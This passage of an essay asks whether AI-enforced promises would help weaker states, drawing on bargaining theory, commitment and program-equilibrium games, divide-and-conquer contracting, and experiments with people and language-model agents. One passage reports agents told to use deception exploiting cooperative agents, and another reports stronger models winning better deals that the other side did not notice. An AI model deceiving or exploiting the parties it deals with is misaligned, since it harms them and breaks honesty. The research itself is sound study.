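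The remaining argument is mostly about timing. While an AI, or a government with powerful AI, still depends on human work, people can offer to produce more in return for binding limits. They lose that leverage as machines take over the work, and the stronger party would then probably stop keeping any informal promise that depended on it. A limit that an enforcer could still uphold afterwards would be more valuable to people, but a stronger party that foresaw the change would have less reason to agree to it.

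### States usually keep a way out

Leaders may refuse to bind themselves even when it would make their promises more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states could make threats credible by "tying their hands", so that backing down became impossible or very damaging. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the introduction to the book *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states rarely do this when the commitment is to go to war, because they want to remain able to stay out of the wrong war.

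According to Reiter, every alliance treaty signed since 1945 contains flexible language that lets a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty. President Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, but Reiter treats this as an exception among American leaders. States have also avoided handing decisions about war to computers. Even the Soviet "Dead Hand" did not let a computer start a nuclear war.

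Reiter finds no clear violations of alliance treaties after 1945. This could mean that the treaties bind their members or that they require too little for anyone to break them. The treaties' flexible wording supports the second explanation, as does Reiter's evidence that the superpowers designed their Cold War alliances to leave room for choice.

States that want to look serious usually prefer to spend money or effort in advance, because this leaves them free to change their minds. But advance spending can't show that a state would restrain itself once dominant, because an aggressive one would spend just as readily.

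Reiter's evidence is most relevant to AI systems that would retaliate or destroy assets automatically. Leaders who avoid binding commitments would probably insist on being able to override such systems. An agreement to transfer a tenth of a harvest is more like a government loan, because if it turns out badly, the strong state loses income but isn't drawn into a nuclear war. Reiter leaves open whether political actors prefer flexibility in other areas, such as drafting constitutions, and expects them to accept tighter limits when they value credibility more than freedom of action.

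One compromise is to make the promise temporary. Forethought suggests a deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to renegotiate near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. That provision may have made the treaty possible.

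An expiry date is a bigger problem for a deal meant as insurance. If one side is far ahead when the term ends, the new terms will favor it, and the other side will lose much of the protection it bargained for. Both sides might also race to be ahead by that date. A leader that insists on an expiry date to keep its options open also gives up some of its own protection, because it could be the one behind when the term ends.

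## Do enforceable promises win the weaker party better terms?

A strong party may have good reasons to accept limits, such as insurance against losing a race, but those reasons don't determine how much it will give away. Enforcement makes more deals possible but doesn't determine which one the parties reach. A treaty can be equally enforceable whether it gives the weaker side half of everything or almost nothing, and both sides may prefer either version to no treaty.

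### Anything from 2.5 units to 6,000

There can be a wide range of deals that leave both sides at least as well off as racing. In Forethought's example, two sides race for 10,000 units, and both value resources logarithmically. If the weaker side has a 10% chance of winning, racing has a value of 0.4 to it and 3.6 to the favourite, equivalent to a guaranteed 2.5 units for the weaker side and 3,981 for the favourite. Both sides would therefore do at least as well as by racing if they agreed to give the weaker side anywhere from 2.5 to 6,019 units (10,000 − 3,981) and the favourite the rest.

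The two sides race if nothing can enforce a deal. With enforcement, both gain from any deal that gives the weaker side more than 2.5 but less than 6,019 units.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases, now called the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must waste nothing, treat the sides alike if their positions are identical, and give the same answer whatever scale each side uses to measure value. Its answer also must not change if the parties rule out a division they would not have chosen anyway.

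If the weaker side gets x units, the rule maximises (log₁₀ x − 0.4) × (log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 3.6).

| Weaker side's share | Its gain in value | Favourite's gain in value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1,150 | 2.66 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 2.90 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 5,000 | 3.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 6,000 | 3.38 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The product peaks at about 1,150 units. The rule is even-handed only in a limited sense, because it takes each side's chance of winning as given. If the odds were even, it would give each side 5,000 units.

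Suppose the favourite can bind itself to a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 2.6 units, and will race if the weaker side refuses. The weaker side does slightly better by accepting, so it accepts, although people in experiments often turn down offers this low. The favourite keeps 9,997.4 units. Enforcement prevents the race but leaves the weaker side almost exactly where it started, like the citizens in Acemoglu's model when the ruler has all the bargaining power.

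If this favourite gave the weaker side 1,150 units instead of 2.6, it would lose only about 13% of its gain from the deal, and the weaker side would end up with over 400 times as much. A favourite with even a little concern for the other side might therefore give that much. But this result depends on the favourite valuing units logarithmically. If it valued every unit equally, it would value the race at about 9,000 units and would never give away more than 1,000.

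### How a weak party can gain by binding itself

In this example, each side would settle for much less than it hopes to get, and each knows this about the other. If the favourite offers 3 units, the weaker side can say it is holding out for 3,000, but the favourite has no reason to believe it, because the weaker side would do better by accepting 3 units than by racing. Schelling's solution from the 1950s, which he restates in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, is that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself, and that a bargainer's freedom may only be "freedom to capitulate".

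For example, the weaker side could have an AI agent negotiate for it that can sign only deals worth at least 3,000 units, and make it impossible for the government to replace the agent before the deadline. The favourite must then choose between a guaranteed 7,000 units and a race worth 3,981 units. It signs, even though the weaker side is no stronger than before and would in fact have accepted 3 units.

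A contract with a third country could serve the same purpose, but less reliably. It would require the weaker side to give that country everything it received from any deal worth less than 3,000 units, making a low offer worthless to the weaker side. But the favourite could offer 100 units and pay the third country a little to waive its claim. The third country would probably agree, because it would get nothing if the talks failed. An automated enforcer with no authority to waive the contract and no use for a bribe would not have this problem.

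The weaker side also has to judge how much it can demand. Suppose it doesn't know whether the favourite puts its chance of winning at 90% or 95%. At 95%, the favourite would give away at most 3,690 units. If the weaker side thinks both estimates are equally likely and binds itself to demand 6,000, it has a 50% chance of getting 6,000 and otherwise has to race. That gamble is worth only about as much to it as a guaranteed 123 units. It would do far better to demand 3,600, which the favourite would accept in either case.

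The stronger party can also bind itself to a demand. An inspection that convinces a weak state that its rival will pay 10% can also convince it that the rival will never pay more. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, they lose the deal, so the outcome depends heavily on who commits first.

### Ten coins and two contracts

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies players who can bind themselves with smart contracts. These are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, and anyone can read them. In the model, a player who deploys a contract gives up some of their own later moves.

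If only one player has a contract, that player becomes the leader and the other can only respond. Economists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described a market in which a dominant firm commits first in 1934. If both players have contracts, the leader is the player with the first contract, who can make its terms depend on the other player's contract. The leader can bring about any outcome that the follower prefers to some other outcome the leader could impose. Having the first contract is never a disadvantage, because the leader can always deploy an empty one.

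Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide 10 whole coins, and each would rather have one coin than none. In the simple version, Ann proposes a split, and if Ben refuses, they both get nothing. In the other version, Ben first does a job that earns Ann 10 coins, and Ann then decides how many to pay him. The second version is closer to the space agreement, where the weak state gives up its alliance years before the strong state has to pay.

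| Who has a contract | Ann proposes, Ben accepts or refuses | Ben works first, Ann pays later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Ann 9, Ben 1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |
| Only Ann | Ann 9, Ben 1 | Ann 9, Ben 1 |
| Only Ben | Ann 1, Ben 9 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |
| Both, Ann's first | Ann 9, Ben 1 | Ann 9, Ben 1 |
| Both, Ben's first | Ann 1, Ben 9 | Ann 1, Ben 9 |

In the simple version, Ben can bind himself by contract to refuse any offer below nine coins, and Ann then does best to offer nine. But if Ann has already bound herself to offer one coin, Ben's contract comes too late, and he accepts the one coin.

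When Ben works first, the two have a commitment problem. With no contracts, Ann would keep all the coins, so Ben doesn't work. If only Ben can make a contract, it doesn't help, because it can't control what Ann does afterwards. If only Ann can make one, she solves the problem by promising the least that will get Ben to work. Ben does well only if Ann can bind herself and he can commit before her. He would then commit to working only if Ann has deployed a contract that pays him nine coins.

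If a proposal to make strong states' promises credible gives only the strong state a way to bind itself, that state can make a deal possible and still set the terms.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give a starker example in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* One player has a coin and can keep it or hand it to another player, who can then trigger a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without contracts, a threat to do so isn't credible, so the owner keeps the coin. If the other player can commit to triggering the war automatically if the owner keeps the coin, the owner hands it over.

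The rules of a procedure can reduce the advantage of committing first. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if commitments don't change its outcome, whatever order the players make them in. They compare two escrow schemes meant to hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. One is resilient, but in the other a seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, which costs the buyer a deposit. A weak state would have good reason to ask for this kind of analysis before joining an enforcement scheme, even one that looked neutral.

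The strong side may also be better at designing contracts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for finding the best contract when there are two contracts and everyone can see every move, but they prove that the general problem is intractable when many players have contracts. A state with better AI could find good strategies that its partners miss.

A joint enforcer could avoid the race to commit by upholding only terms both sides have signed, and refusing to enforce either side's private vow to reject any terms but its own. It could also draw lots for who commits first. In the coin game, that would give Ann and Ben five coins each on average, though one of them would still end up with nine. Neither rule would stop a state from binding itself by some other means.

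### Generous and harsh deals can be equally stable

Ann and Ben commit in turn, but if they chose their devices at the same time, and each device could respond to the other, many more outcomes would be possible.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. The main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each player submits a program that cooperates when the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise, both cooperate. A player who switched to any other program would face defection, so neither gains by switching.

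The same method works in other games and with more players. Each program plays its part in an agreed outcome if all the programs match. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can. Tennenholtz proves that this can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to.

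*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) removes the restriction to independent moves for two-player games. A "folk theorem" usually means a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. In one of the paper's examples, each player either fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Without commitments, both fight, because fighting is better whatever the other does.

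Suppose each player now chooses a device that specifies a lottery over the outcomes, a secret random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If both devices specify the same lottery, a computer adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. Neither player can bias the draw, because the other's number is random. If the lotteries differ, each device makes its fallback move, which here is to fight.

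A lottery that gives each player an even chance of winning the 10 has an expected payoff of 5 for each, while one that gives the stronger player an 80% chance has an expected payoff of 8 for the stronger player and 2 for the weaker. Both deals are stable, because a player who switches to a different device gets at most 2. The weaker player gets no more from the 8–2 deal than from fighting, but can't do better by leaving it. The same set of devices supports both deals and every deal between them.

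Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the players with a coordination problem. They compare it to an estate agent's office with a large, possibly infinite, supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Talking beforehand would help the players settle on a contract, but then they are bargaining again, and a strong state could insist on signing only the 8–2 version.

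The floor may also be lower than what the weaker side would get without a deal, because the theorem guarantees each player only what it could secure if the other did its worst. Suppose a weak state would get 3 without a deal, but a hostile neighbour could hold it down to 1 by doing something that harms them both. A deal worth 1.5 to the weak state could then be stable.

These results show what is mathematically possible. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle. His programs must match exactly to cooperate, so a one-character difference would prevent cooperation even between programs that behave identically. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so that programs that act alike are treated alike. Private information need not be an obstacle either. *Commitment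 games with conditional information revelation* proves a folk theorem for players who can reveal such information on conditions that depend on what the others commit to and reveal.

The parties could narrow the range of outcomes by limiting which commitments the enforcer will uphold. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of commitment devices might support only efficient outcomes, or only "fair" ones. In the race for 10,000 units, suppose the only available enforcer refuses to uphold any deal that gives the weaker side less than 1,000. The favourite can no longer make a binding offer of 2.6 units. Its best take-it-or-leave-it offer is 1,000, which leaves it with 9,000, more than twice what the race is worth to it. This rule would protect the weaker side even if the favourite committed first, but the favourite would try to keep the rule out of the enforcer's charter or build a second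 enforcer without it.

### Playing weak parties off against each other

A strong state bargaining with a single weak state has to offer at least what the weak state would get by refusing. When it bargains with several weak states that depend on each other, it can use enforceable promises to reduce what they would get by refusing.

Suppose three small states, P, Q and R, cooperate to resist a strong neighbour. Staying independent is worth 6 to each if all three do so, 3 to each if only two do, and 1 if only one does. The strong state gains 5 for every small state that signs a treaty of allegiance, and a state that signs gets only what the treaty pays. Independence is worth 18 to the three together, and the strong state would gain only 15 from signing them all, so the best outcome overall is for none to sign.

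The strong state publicly binds itself to three separate offers.

| State | Offer | Why it signs |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6.1 | Independence is worth at most 6, whatever Q and R do |
| Q | 3.1 | P will sign, so independence is worth at most 3 |
| R | 1.1 | P and Q will sign, so independence is worth 1 |

All three small states sign. The strong state pays them 10.3 in total and gains 15, while their combined holdings fall from 18 to 10.3. If the strong state could persuade each small state that the other two were about to sign, it could get all three to sign for 1.1 each.

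Economists call this strategy "divide and conquer". *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan) shows that in a large class of such situations, the strong party does best by ranking the others and winning them over in order, as in the table. The general theory comes from *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999), which covers cases as different as company takeovers and the sale of a nuclear weapon to one of several rival states. When every signature hurts those who haven't signed, a strong party making separate public offers tends to sign too many deals, because each deal leaves the others with less if they refuse.

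A strong party with unlimited power to commit can do better still. Segal proves that it will choose the most efficient outcome and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest available punishment. In the example, the strong state would offer to leave all three states independent for a fee of 4.9 each. If one refused, the agreement would oblige the other two to sign treaties of allegiance, leaving the one that refused with 1. Each state therefore pays and keeps 1.1, compared with the 6 it had before the strong state could make binding promises. The strong state collects 14.7 in total, no state signs a treaty, and no value is lost.

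Transparency helps the strong state. Q accepts 3.1 only because it can see that P's offer is too good to refuse. If the offers were secret, the strong state would be tempted to cut P's, since P would take as little as 1.1 if it expected the others to sign, and Q would know this. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) finds that divide and conquer fails when a dominant seller's customers can't see each other's offers, under reasonable assumptions about what they then believe. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) extends the result to settings that include labour relations and settlement talks. An AI system that could prove to each small state what the others had been promised would remove the protection that secrecy gives them.

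Small states might try to hold out. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) models a strong party making offers to several agents. As in the example, each agent's outside option is better when more of the others are free. The strong party first makes good offers to several agents at once, then approaches the rest one at a time with offers close to the worst outside option. If it can return to the same agent repeatedly, the agents can sometimes delay it, but they always give in eventually and end up worse off than if all had stayed free.

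Divide and conquer isn't always profitable. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in *Naked Exclusion*, stress that a firm can profit from paying customers to shut out a rival only under limited conditions, because the contracts are normally too expensive. If the strong state in the example gained 3 per treaty instead of 5, it would earn 9 and pay 10.3, so it would leave its neighbours alone.

### When can the weak hold together?

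P, Q and R could defeat the separate offers by committing together. Suppose each binds itself to reject any treaty unless all three receive at least 6 each. The strong state would have to pay 18 to gain 15, so it would make no offer. If it gained 8 per treaty instead of 5, the three treaties would be worth 24 to it, and the three states could demand a total of anywhere from 18 to 24.

The pact should keep binding the remaining members if one leaves. Otherwise, the strong state could buy P for 6.1 and then pick off Q and R as before. With Q and R still bound, buying P alone would cost 6.1 and bring in only 5, so the strong state would have no reason to do it. The members must also sign before the strong state makes its offers, and it must be able to see that they can't back out.

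Conditional commitments could help such a pact form. Each state could adopt a contract that takes effect only once the others have adopted the same one, so none risks going first. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes buyers combining against a seller in a similar way. Suppose two identical items are for sale, and three buyers value one at 6, 8 and 10. Normally the top two would each bid slightly more than 6. Instead, the buyer who values an item at 10 commits to bid two cents if the others commit to bid one cent, and otherwise to bid as usual. If they do, that buyer is sure of an item, and the other two draw lots for the second.

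An even chance of a free item is worth 4 to the middle buyer, who would make a profit of about 2 in the normal auction, and 3 to the lowest buyer, who would get nothing. Both therefore cooperate, and the seller's income drops from about 12 to a few cents. But the leader gets the best deal, and the scheme only works if the buyers' interests are fairly similar. If the middle buyer valued an item at more than 12, it would rather pay 6 than gamble, and the leader would have to promise it a free item instead of a chance at one. A coalition of weak states might likewise have to give more to the members most tempted to defect.

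Strong parties can also use enforceable promises to combine against a weaker one. A small state courted by two great powers can usually get good terms by threatening each that it will turn to the other. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, model a row of vendors selling ice lollies along a boardwalk. If walking on to the next vendor costs a customer a tenth of a lolly's value, competition keeps the nearest vendor's price to about a tenth of that value. With conditional commitments, the nearest vendor can threaten to undercut any other vendor that doesn't charge more than it does, and then charge the customer the lolly's full value. They did not think this was feasible on the blockchains of 2024, but warned that sellers would have a strong incentive to try it if it became possible.

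Large coalitions are also fragile if every member must take part. Segal shows that a strong party's all-or-nothing offers stop working on a large group once there is a small chance that any member's reply gets lost. The same arithmetic applies to a pact among weak parties. If 100 states each have a 1% chance of failing to confirm in time, all 100 will confirm only about 37% of the time. A pact that took effect once 90 had joined would be much safer, although each state might then hope to stay out and let the others resist for it.

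Weak states that can't form a pact might still insist on equal treatment. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies what happens when the strong party must offer every partner the same contract. In the example, P won't sign for less than 6 if it expects Q and R to stay independent. Under an equal-treatment rule, the strong state would have to offer all three more than 6, and the total would exceed its gain. The rule fails if P, Q and R expect each other to give in, because each would then accept 1.1.

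The strong state could also act first and pay each small state to promise never to join a pact. Employers once did this with "yellow-dog" contracts, in which workers agreed not to join a union, although a union would have strengthened them all. Segal cites these contracts as a case of the same problem. One worker's promise was cheap to buy because most of the harm fell on other workers. The Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 made such contracts unenforceable in American federal courts. A joint enforcer's charter could include a similar rule, but the weak states would need to secure it before the strong state started buying promises.

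## What do experiments with people and AI agents show?

In theory, enforcement increases what the parties can gain together but doesn't determine how they divide it. Experimenters can test these claims separately by measuring what the whole group earns and what its weaker members earn, but most have focused on the group's total.

### People who can bind themselves

*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports a laboratory test of Acemoglu's argument about political bargains. Groups did better when players had more power to commit, even when only some players had it, but only large increases in that power made a significant difference. Compared with the theory's predictions, players who could barely commit cooperated more, while those who could commit almost fully cooperated less.

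In a doctoral thesis, Zhang studied how participants split the gains from renegotiating a contract that an unexpected change had made wasteful. Some contracts had a strong remedy, which lets the injured party insist on the original promise, while others had a weak one, which gives the injured party only compensation. Nearly everyone tried to renegotiate and most succeeded, whichever remedy they had. The remedy also made little difference to how they split the gains.

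A strong remedy could still be worth having. Suppose it guarantees the injured party 20, a weak remedy guarantees 12, and renegotiation adds 10 in either case. If the two sides always split the 10 equally, the injured party gets 25 under the strong remedy and 17 under the weak one. Better enforcement would then raise the amount the party is guaranteed without changing its share of the gains from renegotiation.

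In Zhang's experiment, enforcement cost nothing and both sides had the same information. An ideal AI enforcer might come close to those conditions, but a treaty between rivals today would not.

### Software agents that learn to commit

Researchers have run similar tests on software agents trained by reinforcement learning, which play a game many times and shift towards whatever earns them more points. Agents that learn separately in games like the prisoner's dilemma tend to end up defecting. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) is an early attempt to fix this by letting agents agree to contracts with binding transfers of reward. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that some such contracts can rule out wasteful outcomes but may divide the gains unequally.

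Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, designed a method that needs no payments. Each turn has three steps:

1. Every agent announces what it proposes to do.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If all of them commit, they have to carry out the plan. If even one refuses, they all act freely.

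Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In more complicated games, their agents learned faster and earned more than agents that learned independently, used reward-transfer contracts, or relied on a mediator.

Requiring everyone to agree gives a weak agent a veto. It also blocks the divide-and-conquer strategy that the strong state used against P, Q and R, because no agent can sign a separate deal that leaves the others worse off. But a veto guarantees an agent only what it would get without a deal. The agents in this experiment learned how their proposals affected the others' willingness to commit. A better learner could in principle use this knowledge to find the least generous proposal a weaker agent would accept.

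### Language models under contract

Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four games in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. They told each model to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. They rescaled the results so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

With nothing to support cooperation, the models averaged 0.07. Showing them detailed records of how new partners had behaved raised the average to only 0.23. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised it to 0.59, letting players delegate their moves to a mediator with a published plan raised it to 0.70, and contracts raised it the most, to 0.80.

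Each model proposed a contract that specified payments between the players for particular moves. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if they all accepted it.

| Model | No contract | Contract | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 0.13 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 0.09 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
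| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

Every model gained from contracts, including GPT-4o, the weakest player. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about 0.28 to 0.69. The two Gemini versions scored above 1, which means they earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated. In these games, a player can do that only if another earns less.

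Skill doesn't fully explain the ranking. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, which let models that occasionally defected exploit it. The scores are also imprecise, with margins of nearly ±0.3 for Claude and Qwen. Still, the results fit the theory fairly well, since enforcement greatly increased the total and left some players with much more of it than others.

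One of the four games resembles the space agreement. The first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. Without a contract, the first player doesn't invest, just as Ben doesn't work for Ann, and both players get 4.

A contract that made the second player pay 11 to the first for keeping everything would solve this, because the second player would be left with 9 instead of 10. The models often failed to find such a contract. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, while the other models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time. More capable models would probably do better on a game this simple, but a real treaty has many more clauses to get right.

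Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned most. Under contracts, the average score rose to almost exactly 1. This is encouraging for a market in AI agents, where a user can replace a poor negotiator. It is less relevant to international politics, because part of the improvement came from weak players dropping out, and a weak state has to accept the deal it gets.

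The models in these games chose their moves at the same time. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem closer to that of a state that gives up its alliance first and is compensated later. Its language-model agents bargain while trying to reach a goal, and cooperating often sets an agent back at first and benefits it only later. The agents could write contracts in computer code, which runs automatically, or in ordinary language, which someone has to interpret. Contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did.

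### Players that can read each other's plans

Players can also make promises credible by showing each other the programs that will act for them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) calculates equilibria for a prisoner's dilemma where each player picks one of twelve programs and both programs are fully visible. In some equilibria the players always cooperate, in one they cooperate 11 times out of 18, and in others they never do. So visibility makes cooperation possible, but the players can still end up in an equilibrium where both defect.

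*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read such programs well enough to rely on them. The researchers showed the models 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. It still scored 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless text, so it was mostly following the logic and not just recognising famous strategies by name.

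Agents running on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Before each new round, an agent could study its opponent's previous program. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to maximise it with no other constraint, and some to use deception where it helped. Agents in the second and third groups exploited the cooperative agents in the first, but only moderately.

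To see which type would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complex game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the unconstrained score-maximisers displaced both other types. So readable code does not reliably favour cooperation, and the result for simple games may not carry over to complex ones.

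The players in those games were equals, but *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) gives one side all the power. A "dictator" has 60 units and can either split them equally with a recipient or keep them all, and the recipient can do nothing about it. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English. The dictator can read the recipient's document before deciding, and a language model works out what the dictator's strategy implies.

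Sharing does well in this game. Glass assumes that the first few units are worth the most, so the dictator loses 0.68 in value by sharing and the recipient gains 3.43. Nine strategies played against each other and against themselves, in both roles. The winner, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it. Selfish, which always keeps everything, came last.

However, this happens because every strategy also has to play the recipient. The published decisions make it possible to score the two roles separately.

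| Strategy | Total as dictator | Total as recipient | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 31.6 | 27.5 | 59.1 |
| Selfish | 37.0 | 3.4 | 40.4 |

Selfish does better than Mirror as a dictator but loses overall because almost nobody shares with it when the roles change. A party that knew it would always be the dictator should therefore take everything, even if it could clearly read the other side's good intentions. Glass notes that Mirror's advantage also holds in a single round if the roles are assigned by chance. Two great powers that might each win a race are roughly in that position, but a small state that isn't competing is not.

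### A stronger model against a weaker one

A party can also be weak because its negotiator is worse. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with AI agents that bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees during a week in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents interviewed the employees at the start, then haggled and closed deals without consulting them again.

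Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The employees didn't know about this part of the experiment or which version would decide who actually got what. That version was one of the two with only Opus agents, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

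For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. People with Haiku therefore missed some trades they could have made and gained less from the trades they did make. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may overstate Opus's haggling skill if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

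The employees who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Employees also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This difference could easily be chance, but with so few people, the survey could also have missed a real preference for Opus.

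Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on what it sold or what it paid, once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for. A weak party may therefore be unable to make up for a worse model by giving it firmer instructions.

Other studies disagree about how much a model's size affects its negotiating results. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) has AI agents negotiate over consumer goods, and finds that larger models win bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model affects the result more than the buyer's does. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) finds no consistently strong link between size and results, except within Google's Gemini family.

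*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between buyers and suppliers, also suggests that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily get more for itself, because capable models tend towards balanced deals. Its results illustrate why the total gains from trade and the way they are split need to be measured separately. In one set of tests, three OpenAI models secured 92% of the possible gains, but delays reduced the value of those gains to 67% of the maximum. Tripling the profit at stake barely changed either figure, but it moved the two smaller models' deals in the buyer's favour, while GPT-5.2's share as buyer stayed fairly stable.

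Some of the disagreement may come from mixing up model size, skill and bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents negotiated over a house, and some started from a weak position, such as a buyer with young children, an impatient wife and no other house to consider. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, often captured the whole surplus as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when it had the advantage. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, sellers with a monopoly got higher prices but closed fewer deals.

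Project Deal is better evidence on the effect of negotiating skill alone, because participants were assigned models at random and many items sold in more than one market. It supports the modest conclusion that a better negotiator can get better terms without the other side realising. It doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### From a staff marketplace to a treaty

In all the contract experiments with AI agents, the software running the game enforced the agreement, and no player could hack it, replace it or grow too powerful for it to control. These experiments can therefore suggest how parties might behave once they have a reliable enforcer, but they can't show whether two states could build one.

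The players also risked little by refusing. An employee whose agent didn't sell a snowboard still had the snowboard, and a language model that rejected a contract lost a few points. A state that expected its rival to dominate it might accept far worse terms than any of these players did. The experiments that compare models mostly leave out this kind of pressure, so they may understate how one-sided an enforceable deal could be.

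They may also understate it, since Anthropic acknowledges that its market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial. A government could train an agent specifically to exploit a rival's negotiator, or give it a more powerful model than any the other side could buy. But governments would also take much more care over a treaty than employees took over items like a bag of ping-pong balls. They could have several advisers check each clause, and people could step in before the agent signed.

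Anthropic's researchers discovered the price gap by selling the same items in several markets with different models. Even a careful government couldn't make that comparison for a permanent treaty. The two states would negotiate it only once, so the weaker one could never observe what a better negotiator would have got. It could rehearse the talks with different models beforehand, but it would have to guess how its rival's agent would bargain.

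## Would guaranteed payments replace a share of power?

Some inclusive deals share only the benefits, such as the income from a gas field, while others also share the decisions, such as whether to drill. A say in decisions can also protect payments. Parliament's say, for example, protected payments to England's lenders after 1688. Weak groups have sometimes won such a say because they had no reason to believe a promise of money alone. If AI made those promises believable, a strong party might offer the money and keep every decision to itself.

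### Why rich elites gave poor people the vote

During the nineteenth century, the rich minorities who ruled Britain and several other European countries gave the vote to people who could use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a response to a commitment problem. In its model, an elite rules a poor majority that can mount a successful revolt only in some years, perhaps because of a war or a slump. The elite would promise in those years to share its income permanently, but it would have no reason to pay once the danger passed, and the poor know this in advance. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because the poor majority then sets taxes even in years when it can't revolt.

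Suppose the elite can hand over at most 10 a year, because people would hide their income from any heavier tax. A revolt is worth 60 to the poor, and everyone values one unit next year as much as 0.9 units today.

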